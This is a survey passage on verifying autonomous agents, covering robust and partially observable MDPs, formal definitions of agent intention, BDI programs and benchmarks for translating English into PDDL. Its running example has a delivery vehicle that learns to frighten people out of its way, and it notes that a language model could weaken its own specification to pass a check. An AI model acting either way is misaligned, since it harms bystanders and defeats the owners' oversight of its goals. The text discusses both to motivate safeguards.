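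An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities in this way. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the general version, which replaces the single function δ with a set of possible functions, called the uncertainty set. An imaginary opponent called nature picks one function from the set, and the agent looks for the strategy that does best when nature makes the worst choice for the agent. Value iteration changes only slightly. For each action, the program first finds the distribution in the set that gives the worst average, then compares the actions. For the vehicle, nature picks 0.2 every time.

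A model with narrow intervals is close to an ordinary MDP. If every interval runs from 0 to 1, nature can choose any listed outcome, and the model becomes an adversarial game like those used in synthesis. Robust models therefore cover the range between exact probabilities and a hostile environment. PRISM and Storm both implement algorithms for them.

The guarantee depends on what nature may do, and Suilen and colleagues distinguish several versions. In the easiest to solve, nature chooses probabilities independently for each state and action, a condition called rectangularity. Suppose the vehicle can use a front or a back crossing, and the same workers use both, so the two frequencies always add up to 0.2, with each between 0.05 and 0.15. A vehicle that divides its slow crossings equally between them faces an average of 0.1 and a risk of 9.5 per cent. A rectangular model lets nature set both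 frequencies to 0.15 at once, which raises the computed worst case to 14 per cent. The model is safe to rely on but too pessimistic. Models that keep the link between the frequencies are generally much harder to solve.

It also matters whether nature chooses the frequency once or again at every step. If the frequency is unknown but constant, the vehicle can estimate it from its first few hundred crossings and adjust. If nature may change it at any time, the vehicle can't use past crossings to predict the next one.

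The order of choices matters here as well. Suppose a forklift will block one of two lanes. If the blocked lane can depend on the vehicle's choice, then in the worst case the vehicle never gets through. If the blocked lane is fixed first but unknown to the vehicle, the vehicle can toss a coin and get through half the time.

Two strategies can have the same worst case without being equally good. If people use the back crossing exactly 20% of the time and the front crossing between 5% and 20% of the time, the front crossing is never the worse choice and may well be better. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies the idea of dominance from best-effort synthesis to choices like this one.

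### Probabilities learned from data

Early work on robots assumed that the probabilities were known. *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) did so both for what the robot would find in each region and for its noisy movements. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) instead estimated the probabilities from the operating records of underwater vehicles, starting from a set of prior beliefs so that no single guess would determine the result.

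Such records can give a confidence interval for the frequency, but a narrow interval takes a lot of data. Suppose the engineer sees people at 100 of 1,000 crossings. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.12. At the upper end, the slow vehicle's risk is 11 per cent, still over the limit. The vehicle meets the limit only if the frequency is at most 0.105, and an interval that narrow requires about 12,000 observed crossings. The guarantee then has two probabilities, a 95 per cent confidence level for the interval and a collision risk of at most 10 per cent.

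Rare events are harder to measure. A tester needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the slow sensors miss fewer than one person in 1,000. People appear at a tenth of the crossings, so the tester would have to observe about 30,000 crossings or stage tests with people who may not behave like those in the yard.

Another kind of bound avoids modelling the environment. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023) describes robots whose plans come partly from a language model. The designers first test the model on sample missions with known solutions and use its scores to set a threshold. In a new mission, the robot keeps every option above the threshold and asks a person for help if more than one remains. The robots complete at least a chosen share of missions, such as 95 per cent, provided that the underlying planner always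 finds a plan when one exists, people give honest help, and new missions come from the same distribution as the samples. The last condition is reasonable for a robot that repeats similar jobs, but an open environment may violate it. Others have used learned Markov models to monitor language-model agents while they run.

### Hidden states and other agents

In an MDP, the agent sees the current state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it sees only an observation, which several states may share, so its strategy must behave the same way after any two histories with the same actions and observations. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that cannot tell two squares apart. A strategy that always takes the same action on the shared observation has no chance of reaching the goal without entering a hazard. A strategy with memory can go east twice, which makes it more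 likely that the robot is in the right square, and then turn south.

The agent has to reason from its belief, a probability for each state it might be in. Because beliefs can take infinitely many values, no algorithm can decide in general whether some strategy reaches a target with at least a given probability when there is no deadline. The vehicle's question concerns 1,000 crossings, so it would remain decidable. For questions without a deadline, tools compute lower and upper bounds on the probability, or search only among strategies with limited memory. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) treats hidden states together with uncertain probabilities, for specifications of infinite runs, by translating the problem into a game.

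Stochastic games combine chance with other decision-makers. In the simplest kind, each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there, and the next state is random. The logic joins PCTL to the coalitions of ATL. The formula

⟨⟨*vehicle*⟩⟩ P≤0.1 [◇≤¹⁰⁰⁰ *hit*]

means that the vehicle has a strategy that keeps the risk within 10 per cent whatever the forklift driver does. An engineer can thus treat pedestrians as random and the driver as a player, instead of treating everyone as an opponent. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, also handles players who move at the same time, and equilibria in which each pursues its own aim, though with tighter restrictions on the formulas.

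In 2021 Kwiatkowska and colleagues named a gap that none of these models filled: they could not represent agents that learn and adapt.

### Models that agents learn and check for themselves

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments*, Delgrange (2026) proposes to fill that gap with world models, which agents learn in order to predict how the environment will respond to their actions. A model checker would be able to analyse these models, which would come with a measure of their reliability, and agents would be able to reuse them from one task to the next. The running example is an agent that delivers packages in a warehouse among workers and other robots.

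The agent would learn from rewards that a program derives from a specification such as "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions". General LTL is poorly suited to this because no finite amount of data is enough to distinguish a vehicle that never hits anyone from one that hits someone once in ten billion crossings, although the second will almost surely hit someone eventually. Delgrange therefore favours logics that give less weight to later events. An agent can learn a nearly optimal strategy for specifications in these logics with high probability from a limited amount of data.

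Verification would then run alongside learning. The agent keeps all the world models that fit its data and adopts a new strategy only if it does better than the current one under all of them. If traffic in the warehouse shifts and the margin of safety shrinks, the verifier rejects risky updates and directs the agent to collect data where it is uncertain. Versions of this method exist, but they need a lot of data and do not scale to general environments.

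Calibration is meant to show when the model can be trusted. In Delgrange's example, an agent trained mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut that seems to offer a high reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the agent has rarely been there and has never met the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified so that the agent does not act on the prediction. Current methods for estimating a model's error often assume that the agent has explored everything or that its data will always come from the same distribution, so the estimates would need to be updated as the agent works.

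For new situations, Delgrange adds a language model. It reads the instructions and the agent's first observations, then proposes a specification and a small world model written as a PRISM program. A checker such as Storm tests the program and returns counterexamples, which the language model uses to revise it. The agent then tries the resulting strategy, collects more observations and repeats the process. If a corridor is blocked, for example, the language model changes the specification and the program, and the agent finds another way.

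The proposal appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas, and the paper reports no experiment with the whole design. Delgrange concedes that the generated programs may be inconsistent, that repeated checking may be too slow, and that errors may grow as models and specifications drift. A deeper problem is that each program is a guess from a few observations. Storm can prove that the program meets a specification, but the proof adds no evidence that the guess is right. Letting the language model revise the specification is riskier still, because the model could weaken it to make it easier to satisfy. Somebody other than the agent would have to approve such changes.

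### What a set of distributions leaves out

Probabilities measured in the past may stop being accurate. A new building next to the yard might double the number of people in the lane. The vehicle could detect this quickly, because over 200 crossings it would meet about 40 people instead of 20, with only about a 4 per cent risk of a collision. A change in the sensors is much harder to detect. If dirt on the lens made the slow vehicle miss one person in 100 instead of one in 1,000, it would have no record of the people it missed. Over 1,000 crossings it would miss about one person, and the collision would be the first sign of the fault.

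The structure of a model can also be wrong in a way that no interval covers. Suppose the vehicle drives fast but looks twice before each crossing. If the two looks fail independently, it misses a person with probability 0.01 × 0.01, and the risk over the season is about 1 per cent. If it misses people because they are standing behind a parked lorry, the second look fails whenever the first does, and the risk is still 63 per cent. Widening the interval around 0.01 does not reveal this dependence, but an engineer who thinks of the lorry can add a state for it.

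An uncertainty set contains different distributions over one fixed list of states, so it can't include possibilities missing from that list. If the list has only *running* and *collided*, even the set of all distributions over it includes none in which a loose cable that nobody anticipated catches on the axle. The same limit applies to any theory that represents ignorance by sets of distributions over a fixed list of outcomes, though infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents with uncertain hypotheses, uses such sets more generally.

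The usual answer is a catch-all outcome, like ⊥ in the office robot's model. A robot caught on a cable counts as having failed to arrive, and the planner can allow for such failures at their past rate without knowing their causes. An engineer could add a state *other* to the vehicle's model and, since nobody knows what would follow, count it as a collision. The slow vehicle already uses 9.5 of the 10 per cent the owner allows, so the probability of *other* could be at most about one in 190,000 at each crossing. Establishing that with 95 per cent confidence would require observing about 560,000 crossings without a single unlisted event. The observers would also have to recognise an unlisted event, and the crushed contact lens would look like an ordinary crossing.

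## What does it mean for an agent to intend something, and can it be checked?

Like people, agents in open environments cannot guarantee outcomes, because unforeseen events can upset any plan. If a child runs out from behind a parked lorry and a careful driver cannot stop in time, nobody accuses the driver of trying to hit the child. The driver controlled what they were trying to do, but not the outcome. Some researchers want to specify agents in the same way, by their aims as well as by outcomes.

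An agent's intention is what the agent itself aims at, which may differ from what people require of it. One delivery vehicle wears a groove in the floor by always following the same line. Another has learned by trial and error that people jump aside if it drives at them fast and brakes late, so it does this whenever somebody is in its way. It has never hit anyone, and it delivers on time. Both vehicles satisfy □¬*hit* ∧ □◇*deliver*, which requires only that they never hit anyone and keep making deliveries.

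A requirement against the groove is easy to add, but one against frightening people is harder to write. "Never frighten anyone" is unrealizable, since a nervous worker may jump even when a slow vehicle comes round a corner. Limiting how often people are frightened is no better, because a considerate vehicle among nervous workers could exceed the limit while an aggressive one among calm workers stayed within it. The owner wants the vehicle never to use people's fear as a means of getting past them, which is a requirement about its intentions.

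### Intention as a persistent goal

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that intentions are more than strong desires. A person can desire two incompatible things, but their intentions have to be compatible. Intentions also last, and they prompt planning. For example, someone who intends to be in Bordeaux on Monday starts looking at trains. *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) formalized this theory by defining intention in terms of belief, choice and time.

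Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, a lecture course, set the definition out compactly. Bel p means that p holds in every state the agent considers possible. Choice p means that p holds in every state the agent prefers among those. The definition then has three layers:

- The agent has p as a goal if it believes that p is false now and prefers only futures in which p becomes true: Bel ¬p ∧ Choice ◇p.
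- The goal is persistent if the agent does not drop it before it believes either that p is true or that p can never be true.
- The agent intends p if p is a persistent goal and, in the futures it prefers, the agent itself does something after which it believes p.

The vehicle intends to get past the person in its way if it believes it has not yet done so, prefers only futures in which it gets past them by its own action, and does not give up until it believes it has succeeded or never can. This definition is too strict for a vehicle whose owner may cancel the delivery, so Cohen and Levesque also allow an agent to drop a goal when the reason for it disappears.

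Cohen and Levesque wanted their definition to solve the side-effect problem, which the textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* also calls the "package deal" problem. Someone who intends to go to the dentist, and believes that it will hurt, does not thereby intend to be in pain. So the formula

Intend p ∧ Bel □(p → q) → Intend q

should not be a law of the logic. Let p be "the vehicle has made a thousand deliveries" and q "there is a groove". The vehicle's preferred futures all lie among those it considers possible. If it is sure that a thousand deliveries will wear a groove, every future it prefers contains one, so the groove counts as a goal. But it need not be a persistent goal. If the vehicle learned that the floor might be hard enough to resist, it would be content with futures that had deliveries and no groove. It would have dropped the groove without believing either that there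 was one or that there could never be one.

This solution works only if the vehicle changes its mind, because the definition considers only the course that events actually take. If the vehicle stays sure that its thousand deliveries will wear a groove in the floor, and completes them, the groove remains in all its preferred futures until it appears. The groove then counts as a persistent goal, and since the vehicle makes it by driving, by this definition the vehicle intends it.

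Herzig and Lorini raise a different objection, that the definition requires no causal link between the agent's act and the result. Under the definition, a man would intend a sunny day because he has breakfast just before sunrise. They add the condition that the agent believes the others, including nature, will not bring p about without it. The vehicle then intends that the person step aside only if it thinks they would otherwise stay. A vehicle that expects the person to leave in five minutes but frightens them to save time does not count as intending this, because "eventually" has no deadline. The engineer can fix this by defining p as the person having gone within ten seconds.

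### Belief, desire and intention as separate attitudes

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) made intention a basic notion alongside belief and desire instead of defining it in terms of them. The whole tradition is now called BDI, for belief, desire and intention.

In their logic a possible world is a tree whose branches are the choices open to the agent, and several trees together represent the agent's uncertainty. At each moment the agent has one set of trees for its beliefs, another for its goals and a third for its intentions. It believes, wants or intends whatever is true in every tree of the corresponding set. Every belief tree must contain a goal tree, which keeps only the branches the agent desires, and every goal tree must contain an intention tree, which keeps only the branches the agent commits itself to follow. One axiom connects intention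 to action by requiring that an agent attempt any basic action it intends, although the environment may make the attempt fail.

The conditions do not require the converse, so some goal trees and intention trees may not be part of any belief tree. This solves the side-effect problem even for an agent whose beliefs never change. The vehicle may be certain that a thousand deliveries will wear a groove and still not intend the groove, if one of its intention trees contains the deliveries but no groove. The solution is odd because it depends on a future that the vehicle considers impossible.

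The same freedom causes trouble with the vehicle that frightens people. Suppose it is certain that the vehicle can get past a person only by frightening them. Getting past then always comes with fright, just as a thousand deliveries always come with a groove. In both cases the agent intends p and believes □(p → q), and the logic does not require it to intend q. That is right for a side effect like the groove, but wrong for a necessary means like the fright. An engineer can add *frightened* to the vehicle's intentions, but the logic does not derive it from the vehicle's plan.

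The logic is more informative about when an agent gives up. Rao and Georgeff describe three strategies of commitment:

| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until it | If a person will not leave the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | believes it has succeeded | it keeps trying |
| Single-minded | believes it has succeeded, or stops believing that it can | it stops when it concludes that the lane will not clear |
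| Open-minded | believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | it stops if the owner cancels the delivery |

As a formula, with a version of U that allows the second part never to happen, blind commitment is

INTEND ∀◇φ → ∀(INTEND ∀◇φ U BEL φ)

Another axiom requires the agent to eventually give up every intention. Together, the two axioms imply that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. So if the lane never clears, a blindly committed vehicle must eventually believe, falsely, that it has delivered. The theorem guarantees actual success only for an agent whose beliefs are true. Rao and Georgeff concede that some conditions in their theorems, such as the goal remaining achievable, are outside the agent's control.

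### Checking what a program decides

These logics describe ideal agents. To check a real one, somebody has to find its beliefs and intentions, which is easy if a programmer put them there. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe systems that represent their information as beliefs, their motivation as desires and their decisions as intentions. Some programming languages also represent such states explicitly. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, 2003) compares AGENT-0, a simple early example, with five other languages. An AGENT-0 program lists what the agent can do, what it believes at the start, and rules for making commitments. For instance, an orange seller commits itself to shipping an order if it believes that it has enough oranges in store and that the price is high enough. The interpreter repeatedly reads new messages, updates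 the beliefs and commitments, and carries out the commitments that are due.

AGENT-0 had no formal semantics, or mathematical account of what a program does, so nobody could strictly prove anything about its programs. Later languages do have one. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster explain in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013) how this makes an agent's decisions checkable. They divide a machine into ordinary control software, which steers and brakes, and a small BDI program, which makes the high-level decisions. They then model-check the BDI program itself. Their group's tool, AJPF, runs the program through every combination of incoming reports and checks LTL formulas about the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions.

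The delivery vehicle might have two rules. If it has a package to deliver and believes *clear*, it goes. If it has a package to deliver and believes *person*, it waits. The property to prove is that it never chooses what it believes to be unsafe:

□(*go* → ¬Bel *person*)

The checker finds a counterexample in which the camera reports a person while the radar reports a clear lane, the program stores both beliefs, and the first rule fires. The engineer changes this rule to also require that the vehicle does not believe *person*, and the proof then succeeds for every sequence of reports.

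The proof makes no assumption about how people behave or whether the reports are true. The theorem still holds if the vehicle hits a worker who steps out from behind a lorry, because the vehicle did not know the worker was there. For the same reason, the theorem is too weak on its own. It also holds for a vehicle whose only rule is "go unless you believe there is a person", which would keep driving without seeing anything if its camera failed. The engineer should therefore also require □(*go* → Bel *clear*), so that the vehicle goes only when it believes the way is clear. The proof does not cover how often the vehicle's beliefs are true, which depends on the sensors and has to be estimated statistically.

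Neither the groove nor the fright appears in this program, so the checker cannot detect either. If the programmer adds a belief *soft floor*, the checker can determine whether the vehicle ever knowingly drives the same line over soft ground. If a plan contains the subgoal "make the person step aside", the checker can find that subgoal among the vehicle's intentions. But the programmer might have written the same manoeuvre as "approach quickly, brake, continue", which would frighten people just as much without any entry in the vehicle's data referring to them.

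The method depends on explicit beliefs because a BDI program chooses its actions by rules that read its list of beliefs. When the checker finds *person* on that list, it has found what the program acts on. A neural network calculates its action from many internal values, and nobody has designated any of them as the belief that a person is ahead. A language-model agent may write "the lane is clear" before it acts, but nothing guarantees that its action depends on that sentence. The theorem can't be stated for such agents until somebody defines what counts as a belief.

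### The reasons for an action

A second tradition infers an agent's intentions from how its choice would change if the world were different. It uses causal models, in which variables depend on one another through known functions. Some variables are set by chance, at least one is the agent's decision, and others measure the agent's utility, meaning how good the result is for it. A setting fixes everything random, so a setting and a policy together determine every outcome.

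Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner gave a definition of this kind in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, an agent intends to influence a variable if the variable is part of its reason for preferring its action to another. It intends to bring about a particular outcome if that outcome is also the best of those possible under its policy.

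*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) keeps the idea of influence but rejects the second step. Its example is a video recommender that wants its user to keep watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the recommender but one it cannot affect. On the paper's reading of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the recommender intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep, which is the reverse of the right answer.

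Ward and colleagues build their own definition from the idea that an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

Suppose the vehicle gains 10 points for getting past and loses 1 for accelerating and braking hard. If it drives at the person, they are frightened and step aside, so the vehicle gets past and scores 9. If it drives gently, the person stays where they are and it scores 0. To apply the test, we guarantee one outcome at a time and check whether driving gently would then be at least as good as driving at the person.

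| Guaranteed outcome | Value of driving gently | Does the vehicle intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | |
| The vehicle gets past | 10 | Yes |
| The person steps aside | 10 | Yes |
| The person takes fright | 10 | Yes |

The last row assumes that fright makes people step aside. Suppose instead that they move because they see the vehicle coming, and the fright is only a by-product. Guaranteeing the fright then leaves the gentle vehicle stuck behind a frightened person who has not moved. Its value is 0, so the vehicle intends that people step aside but does not intend to frighten them. Changing that one arrow in the causal model changes the verdict, and inspecting the vehicle's software would not settle which arrow is right. An owner who wants to stop this behaviour should forbid the vehicle to intend that people get out of its way, whatever makes them move.

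By the same test, the vehicle does not intend the groove. Suppose the direct line is worth 10 and a varied route, which is longer, is worth 8. If the floor were certain to wear anyway, the varied route would still be worth 8, so the vehicle would still prefer the direct line.

The definition has two refinements for harder cases. First, an agent may have several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Someone may donate to charity to help people, impress friends and reduce a tax bill. The definition therefore fixes a whole set of outcomes at once, and requires the set to be as small as possible to exclude side effects, such as a subscription to the charity's newsletter. Second, an agent may aim at an outcome only in some circumstances. If the person in the lane was about to leave anyway, driving at them made no difference, so the vehicle did not intentionally cause them to leave on that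 occasion.

In the formal version, an agent with policy π intentionally causes an outcome if there is an alternative policy π′, a set of outcomes Y that includes this one, and a set of settings W, such that

E[utility of π] ≤ E[utility of π′ when Y is fixed, in the settings W, as π would have made it]

and no smaller Y or W will do. E stands for the expected value over the random settings. Each variable in Y can have its own set of settings, and the setting at issue must be in the set for the outcome at issue.

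The definition implies a criterion that can be checked on a diagram. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, a path of one or more arrows must lead from its decision to that outcome, and another from the outcome to its utility. For the vehicle that frightens people, the path runs from the decision through fright, stepping aside and getting past to the utility. For the groove, an arrow leads from the decision to the floor but none leads from the floor to anything else, so the criterion rules out intention whatever the functions and probabilities are. Ward and colleagues also prove a converse, that wherever such a path exists, the agent has the intention for some functions and probabilities. A path therefore shows only that the intention is possible. If the groove kept the wheels on course and saved energy, there would be a path through the floor to the utility, and whether the agent intended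 the groove would depend on the functions and probabilities.

The criterion needs only the diagram, so engineers can use it before they build the agent. Ward and colleagues mention path-specific objectives, which reward an agent for its influence along only some paths. For example, the vehicle could get credit for getting past only if the person would also have moved aside for a gentle vehicle. If the person would have stayed put for a gentle vehicle, driving at them then earns −1 instead of 9, and driving gently earns 0. The designers would need a model of how people react to a gentle vehicle.

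What an agent intends depends on what it believes about the world. Ward and colleagues use an example from philosophy in which Louis, on his way to murder his uncle, loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he did not know who it was. Similarly, a vehicle that mistakes a crouching worker for a plastic sheet and drives up fast to blow the sheet away does not intend to frighten anyone.

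### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Nobody can read a trained neural network's causal model or utility, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition. It treats the agent as a function from environments to policies, so the agent may adopt a new policy when its environment changes. If an observer fixes an outcome in the environment and the agent's policy changes, and no smaller intervention would have changed it, the agent intended the outcome. To test the vehicle, the engineer could arrange for people to step aside whenever it approaches, let it adapt, and see whether it still drives at them.

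The two definitions agree if the agent always finds the best policy for every altered environment and departs from a default policy only for a strictly better one. Otherwise they can disagree. For example, a vehicle that drives at people out of fixed habit will keep doing so when the lane clears by itself, so the test detects no intention, even though people in the yard are just as frightened.

This definition can distinguish two vehicles that have the same traces in the present yard, with the same probabilities, but would act differently in an altered yard where people stepped aside unprompted. No specification of behaviour in the present yard can do this. But if the engineer adds the altered yard to the model, with a proposition that marks which yard the vehicle is in, the two vehicles have different sets of traces. The requirement that a vehicle drive the same way in both yards is then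 a hyperproperty, which existing theory covers. The hard part is knowing which alterations to include.

Ward and colleagues applied the test to a trained agent whose behaviour others had already studied in CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player has to reach a coin. The agent had been trained with the coin always at the right-hand end, and it ran there even when the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it. Guaranteeing the coin did not change its behaviour, so it had not intended to get the coin, however often it collected one. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped running to the end when the coin was within reach, so it did intend to get the coin. Strictly, the test should cover every set of outcomes that includes the coin, but Ward and colleagues call that infeasible.

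They then tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, it had intended the user to get help. In another demonstration, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said "banana", but kept hinting if the user said "apple". When it was also told that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it steered the conversation towards "monkey" first, so the test detected an intended means as well as an intended end.

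In one test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition wrongly implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user mentioned one, in which case it resembles Louis. Or it may have understood from the start, and the extra sentence changed how it balanced being helpful against being harmless. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive.

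These demonstrations used a model that is now several generations old. Ward and colleagues counted a policy as changed if the meaning of the reply changed, but small differences in a prompt's wording can also change a language model's replies. A stronger test would repeat each conversation many times and compare the change in replies with the change caused by adding an irrelevant sentence.

### Comparing a policy with the best and the worst

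Filip Cano Córdoba, Samuel Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, avoid the question of utility altogether. They model the situation as a Markov decision process. For a given event, a probabilistic model checker computes its highest probability under any policy, its lowest, and its probability under the agent's own policy π. Two numbers follow:

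scope of agency = Pmax − Pmin

intention quotient = (Pπ − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

The scope measures how much the agent could influence the event. The quotient measures how close its policy came to making the event as likely as possible. High values of both are evidence that the agent acted intentionally. If the scope is zero, the quotient is undefined, which fits the principle that nobody can intentionally cause what they cannot affect.

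Suppose the most aggressive policy frightens the person in the lane with probability 0.9, the most considerate with 0.1, and the vehicle's own with 0.86. The scope is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.95, which is strong evidence of intent. But the scope and the quotient are both 1 for the groove, because a vehicle that always drives the same line will certainly wear one and a vehicle that varies its route might never do so. An agent that aims at an event can therefore get the same numbers as one whose real aim happens to require the same actions.

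Córdoba and colleagues partly remedy this by generating related scenarios and assessing the agent's behaviour in those too. Suppose some scenarios have a soft floor beside the direct line instead of under it. A vehicle that wanted a groove would move over to the soft floor, and one that wanted short trips would stay on the direct line. The quotient would then fall towards 0 for the second vehicle. The remedy works only if somebody includes a scenario in which the two aims lead to different behaviour. In the paper's case study, the method distinguished intentional traffic collisions from accidental ones.

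The method also needs a model of what the agent knew. If a dirty camera hides the person, the vehicle may drive straight at them by accident and still score 0.95. To avoid this error, the investigator has to add the camera's failures to the model and compare the vehicle only with policies that had no more information than it did.

### What the definitions assume

Every definition so far relies on something the observer supplies. The definitions of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff require the agent's beliefs. Ward and colleagues' first definition requires the agent's utility, and their second requires a causal model shared with the observer. Córdoba and colleagues' definition requires a choice of event and of scenarios. An observer who supplies the wrong utility can reach the wrong verdict from correct data. If the vehicle's designers assume it values only punctuality, they will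 never ask whether training has taught it to value something else.

In reply, Ward and colleagues cite a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent that adapts almost optimally to a wide range of interventions must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment. An observer with a correct model may therefore assume that the agent's is similar. This helps only with agents that adapt well. Ward and colleagues called GPT-4 "arguably" such an agent, but conceded that it is unclear how far language models fit the description. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Everitt and others, measured what each model could do on separate subtasks, then checked whether it used those abilities fully when it had a goal that required them. Most of the models did not. A model that doesn't change its behaviour in Ward's test might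 therefore have had no intention, or might have failed to take advantage of the change.

The rival definitions also cover different kinds of intention. Cohen and Levesque, and Rao and Georgeff, describe commitments to future results, whereas Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts now. Lawyers distinguish direct intent, which covers results that a person desires, including necessary means, from indirect intent, which extends to side effects that the person knew were almost certain. Someone who blows up an aircraft to collect insurance on it does not desire the passengers' deaths but is still guilty of murder. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent. If the vehicle knew that it would wear a groove, it may have intended the groove indirectly, and an owner with a ruined floor might not care whether the intent was direct. Direct intent is the relevant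 notion for the fright, because the owner objects to the use of fear.

Murray Shanahan has warned against applying words such as "believes" and "intends" to language models, because they lead people to imagine a human mind. Ward and colleagues answer that defining intention only by behaviour under interventions makes the word precise and testable. This is enough for engineering, where "the vehicle intends people to step aside" can mean that it would drive gently if they were going to step aside anyway. The definition does not settle whether the agent deserves blame.

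The absence of an intention is a weak guarantee under any definition of intention. The vehicle that crushes a contact lens it cannot see has no beliefs or intentions about lenses, so it passes every test in this section. A guarantee about intentions still holds when unforeseen events occur because it doesn't cover their results.

### Building agents with explicit intentions

If the intentions of learned agents are hard to infer, designers could build them in. Dignum and Dignum (2026) argue in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that designers of language-model agents should return to the concepts of multi-agent research, above all explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. They write that intentions are implicit in current language-model agents, so an observer has to infer them from behaviour. Such an agent may be flexible and still do something its user would never have wanted.

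In one of their examples, an agent has to make an appointment with a particular person. That person isn't available, so the agent books a meeting with somebody else instead of trying another day. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, it should have kept its intention to arrange a meeting with that person, or dropped it on concluding that no date was possible and told the user. The Dignums similarly want a flight-booking agent to detect when it has tried every reasonable connection, so that it gives up before sending someone from Amsterdam to Paris via Rome.

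They propose starting with a traditional agent and having a language model fill in specific parts, such as the practical details of a complex action. The traditional agent then checks whether the result is as expected. They accept that traditional agents are limited because people must supply all their knowledge by hand. But they argue that an agent that stops and asks is often better than one that always produces some result, since other agents may act on a bad result before anyone notices it.

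A simpler device, a runtime monitor that compares the name in the calendar with the name in the request, could catch the wrong appointment without a theory of intention. Explicit intentions add a record of why the agent took each step and a rule for when it should give up, and both become more useful as tasks get longer. They also make model checking possible again, because the outer program has rules and a list of beliefs. An engineer could prove that the program never sends a payment that it believes the user has not approved.

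The proof would not cover how beliefs get onto the list. If a language model adds *approved* after reading the user's emails, it could do so wrongly because it misread an email or because an email was forged, and the program will then send the money without violating its specification. The engineer can allow only a trusted source to add that belief, such as a button that the user presses. But an agent in an open environment also needs many beliefs for which there is no such source, such as whether a stranger's message is sincere.

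## Can what people want from an agent be written as a formal specification?

Every method so far starts from a formula somebody has already written, and none can establish that the formula captures what the factory's owner wants. The owner states requirements in English. Some of them conflict, and some use words such as "busy" that nobody has defined. Translating the requirements into a formula, resolving the conflicts and defining the vague words are separate problems.

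### Translating English into a planning language

Language models can turn English descriptions into formal ones, and the evidence on how well they do it has changed quickly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), calls specification the bottleneck because on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into PDDL had the right meaning. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard input language for planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. A planner reads a domain file, which defines the possible actions with the conditions each requires and the effects it has, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

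The percentages come from Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*. They used templates to generate 145,918 pairs of an English description and a correct problem file, for three toy worlds in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact ("b2 is on b3"), while others summarise, for example by saying to turn each stack upside down. The language model received the description and the domain file and had to write the problem file.

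Grading is difficult because many files can describe the same task. Suppose there are three blocks, and the goal is to have block 1 on block 2 and block 2 on block 3. Adding that block 3 is on the table doesn't change the goal, since block 3 can't be anywhere else. The grading program therefore adds all such implied facts to both files, then looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the files identical.

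GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote files that a planner could read in 96.1 per cent of cases and solve in 94.4 per cent, but only 24.8 per cent described the right task. The higher figure of 34.2 per cent comes from a smaller Google model, Gemma 2 27B, after further training on the benchmark's own examples, so the range covers two models tested under different conditions. Many of the errors came from adding object types that the supplied domain files did not use, and had little to do with understanding English. The models probably added these types because other published versions of the puzzles use them. Accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored types in grading.

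Newer models have made both figures obsolete. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on about 60 problems per run from the same benchmark in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. On the first attempt, 93 to 98 per cent of the files they wrote were equivalent to the correct one. After up to two rounds of automatic feedback, Opus 4.7 reached 100 per cent. The much smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached only 27 to 42 per cent.

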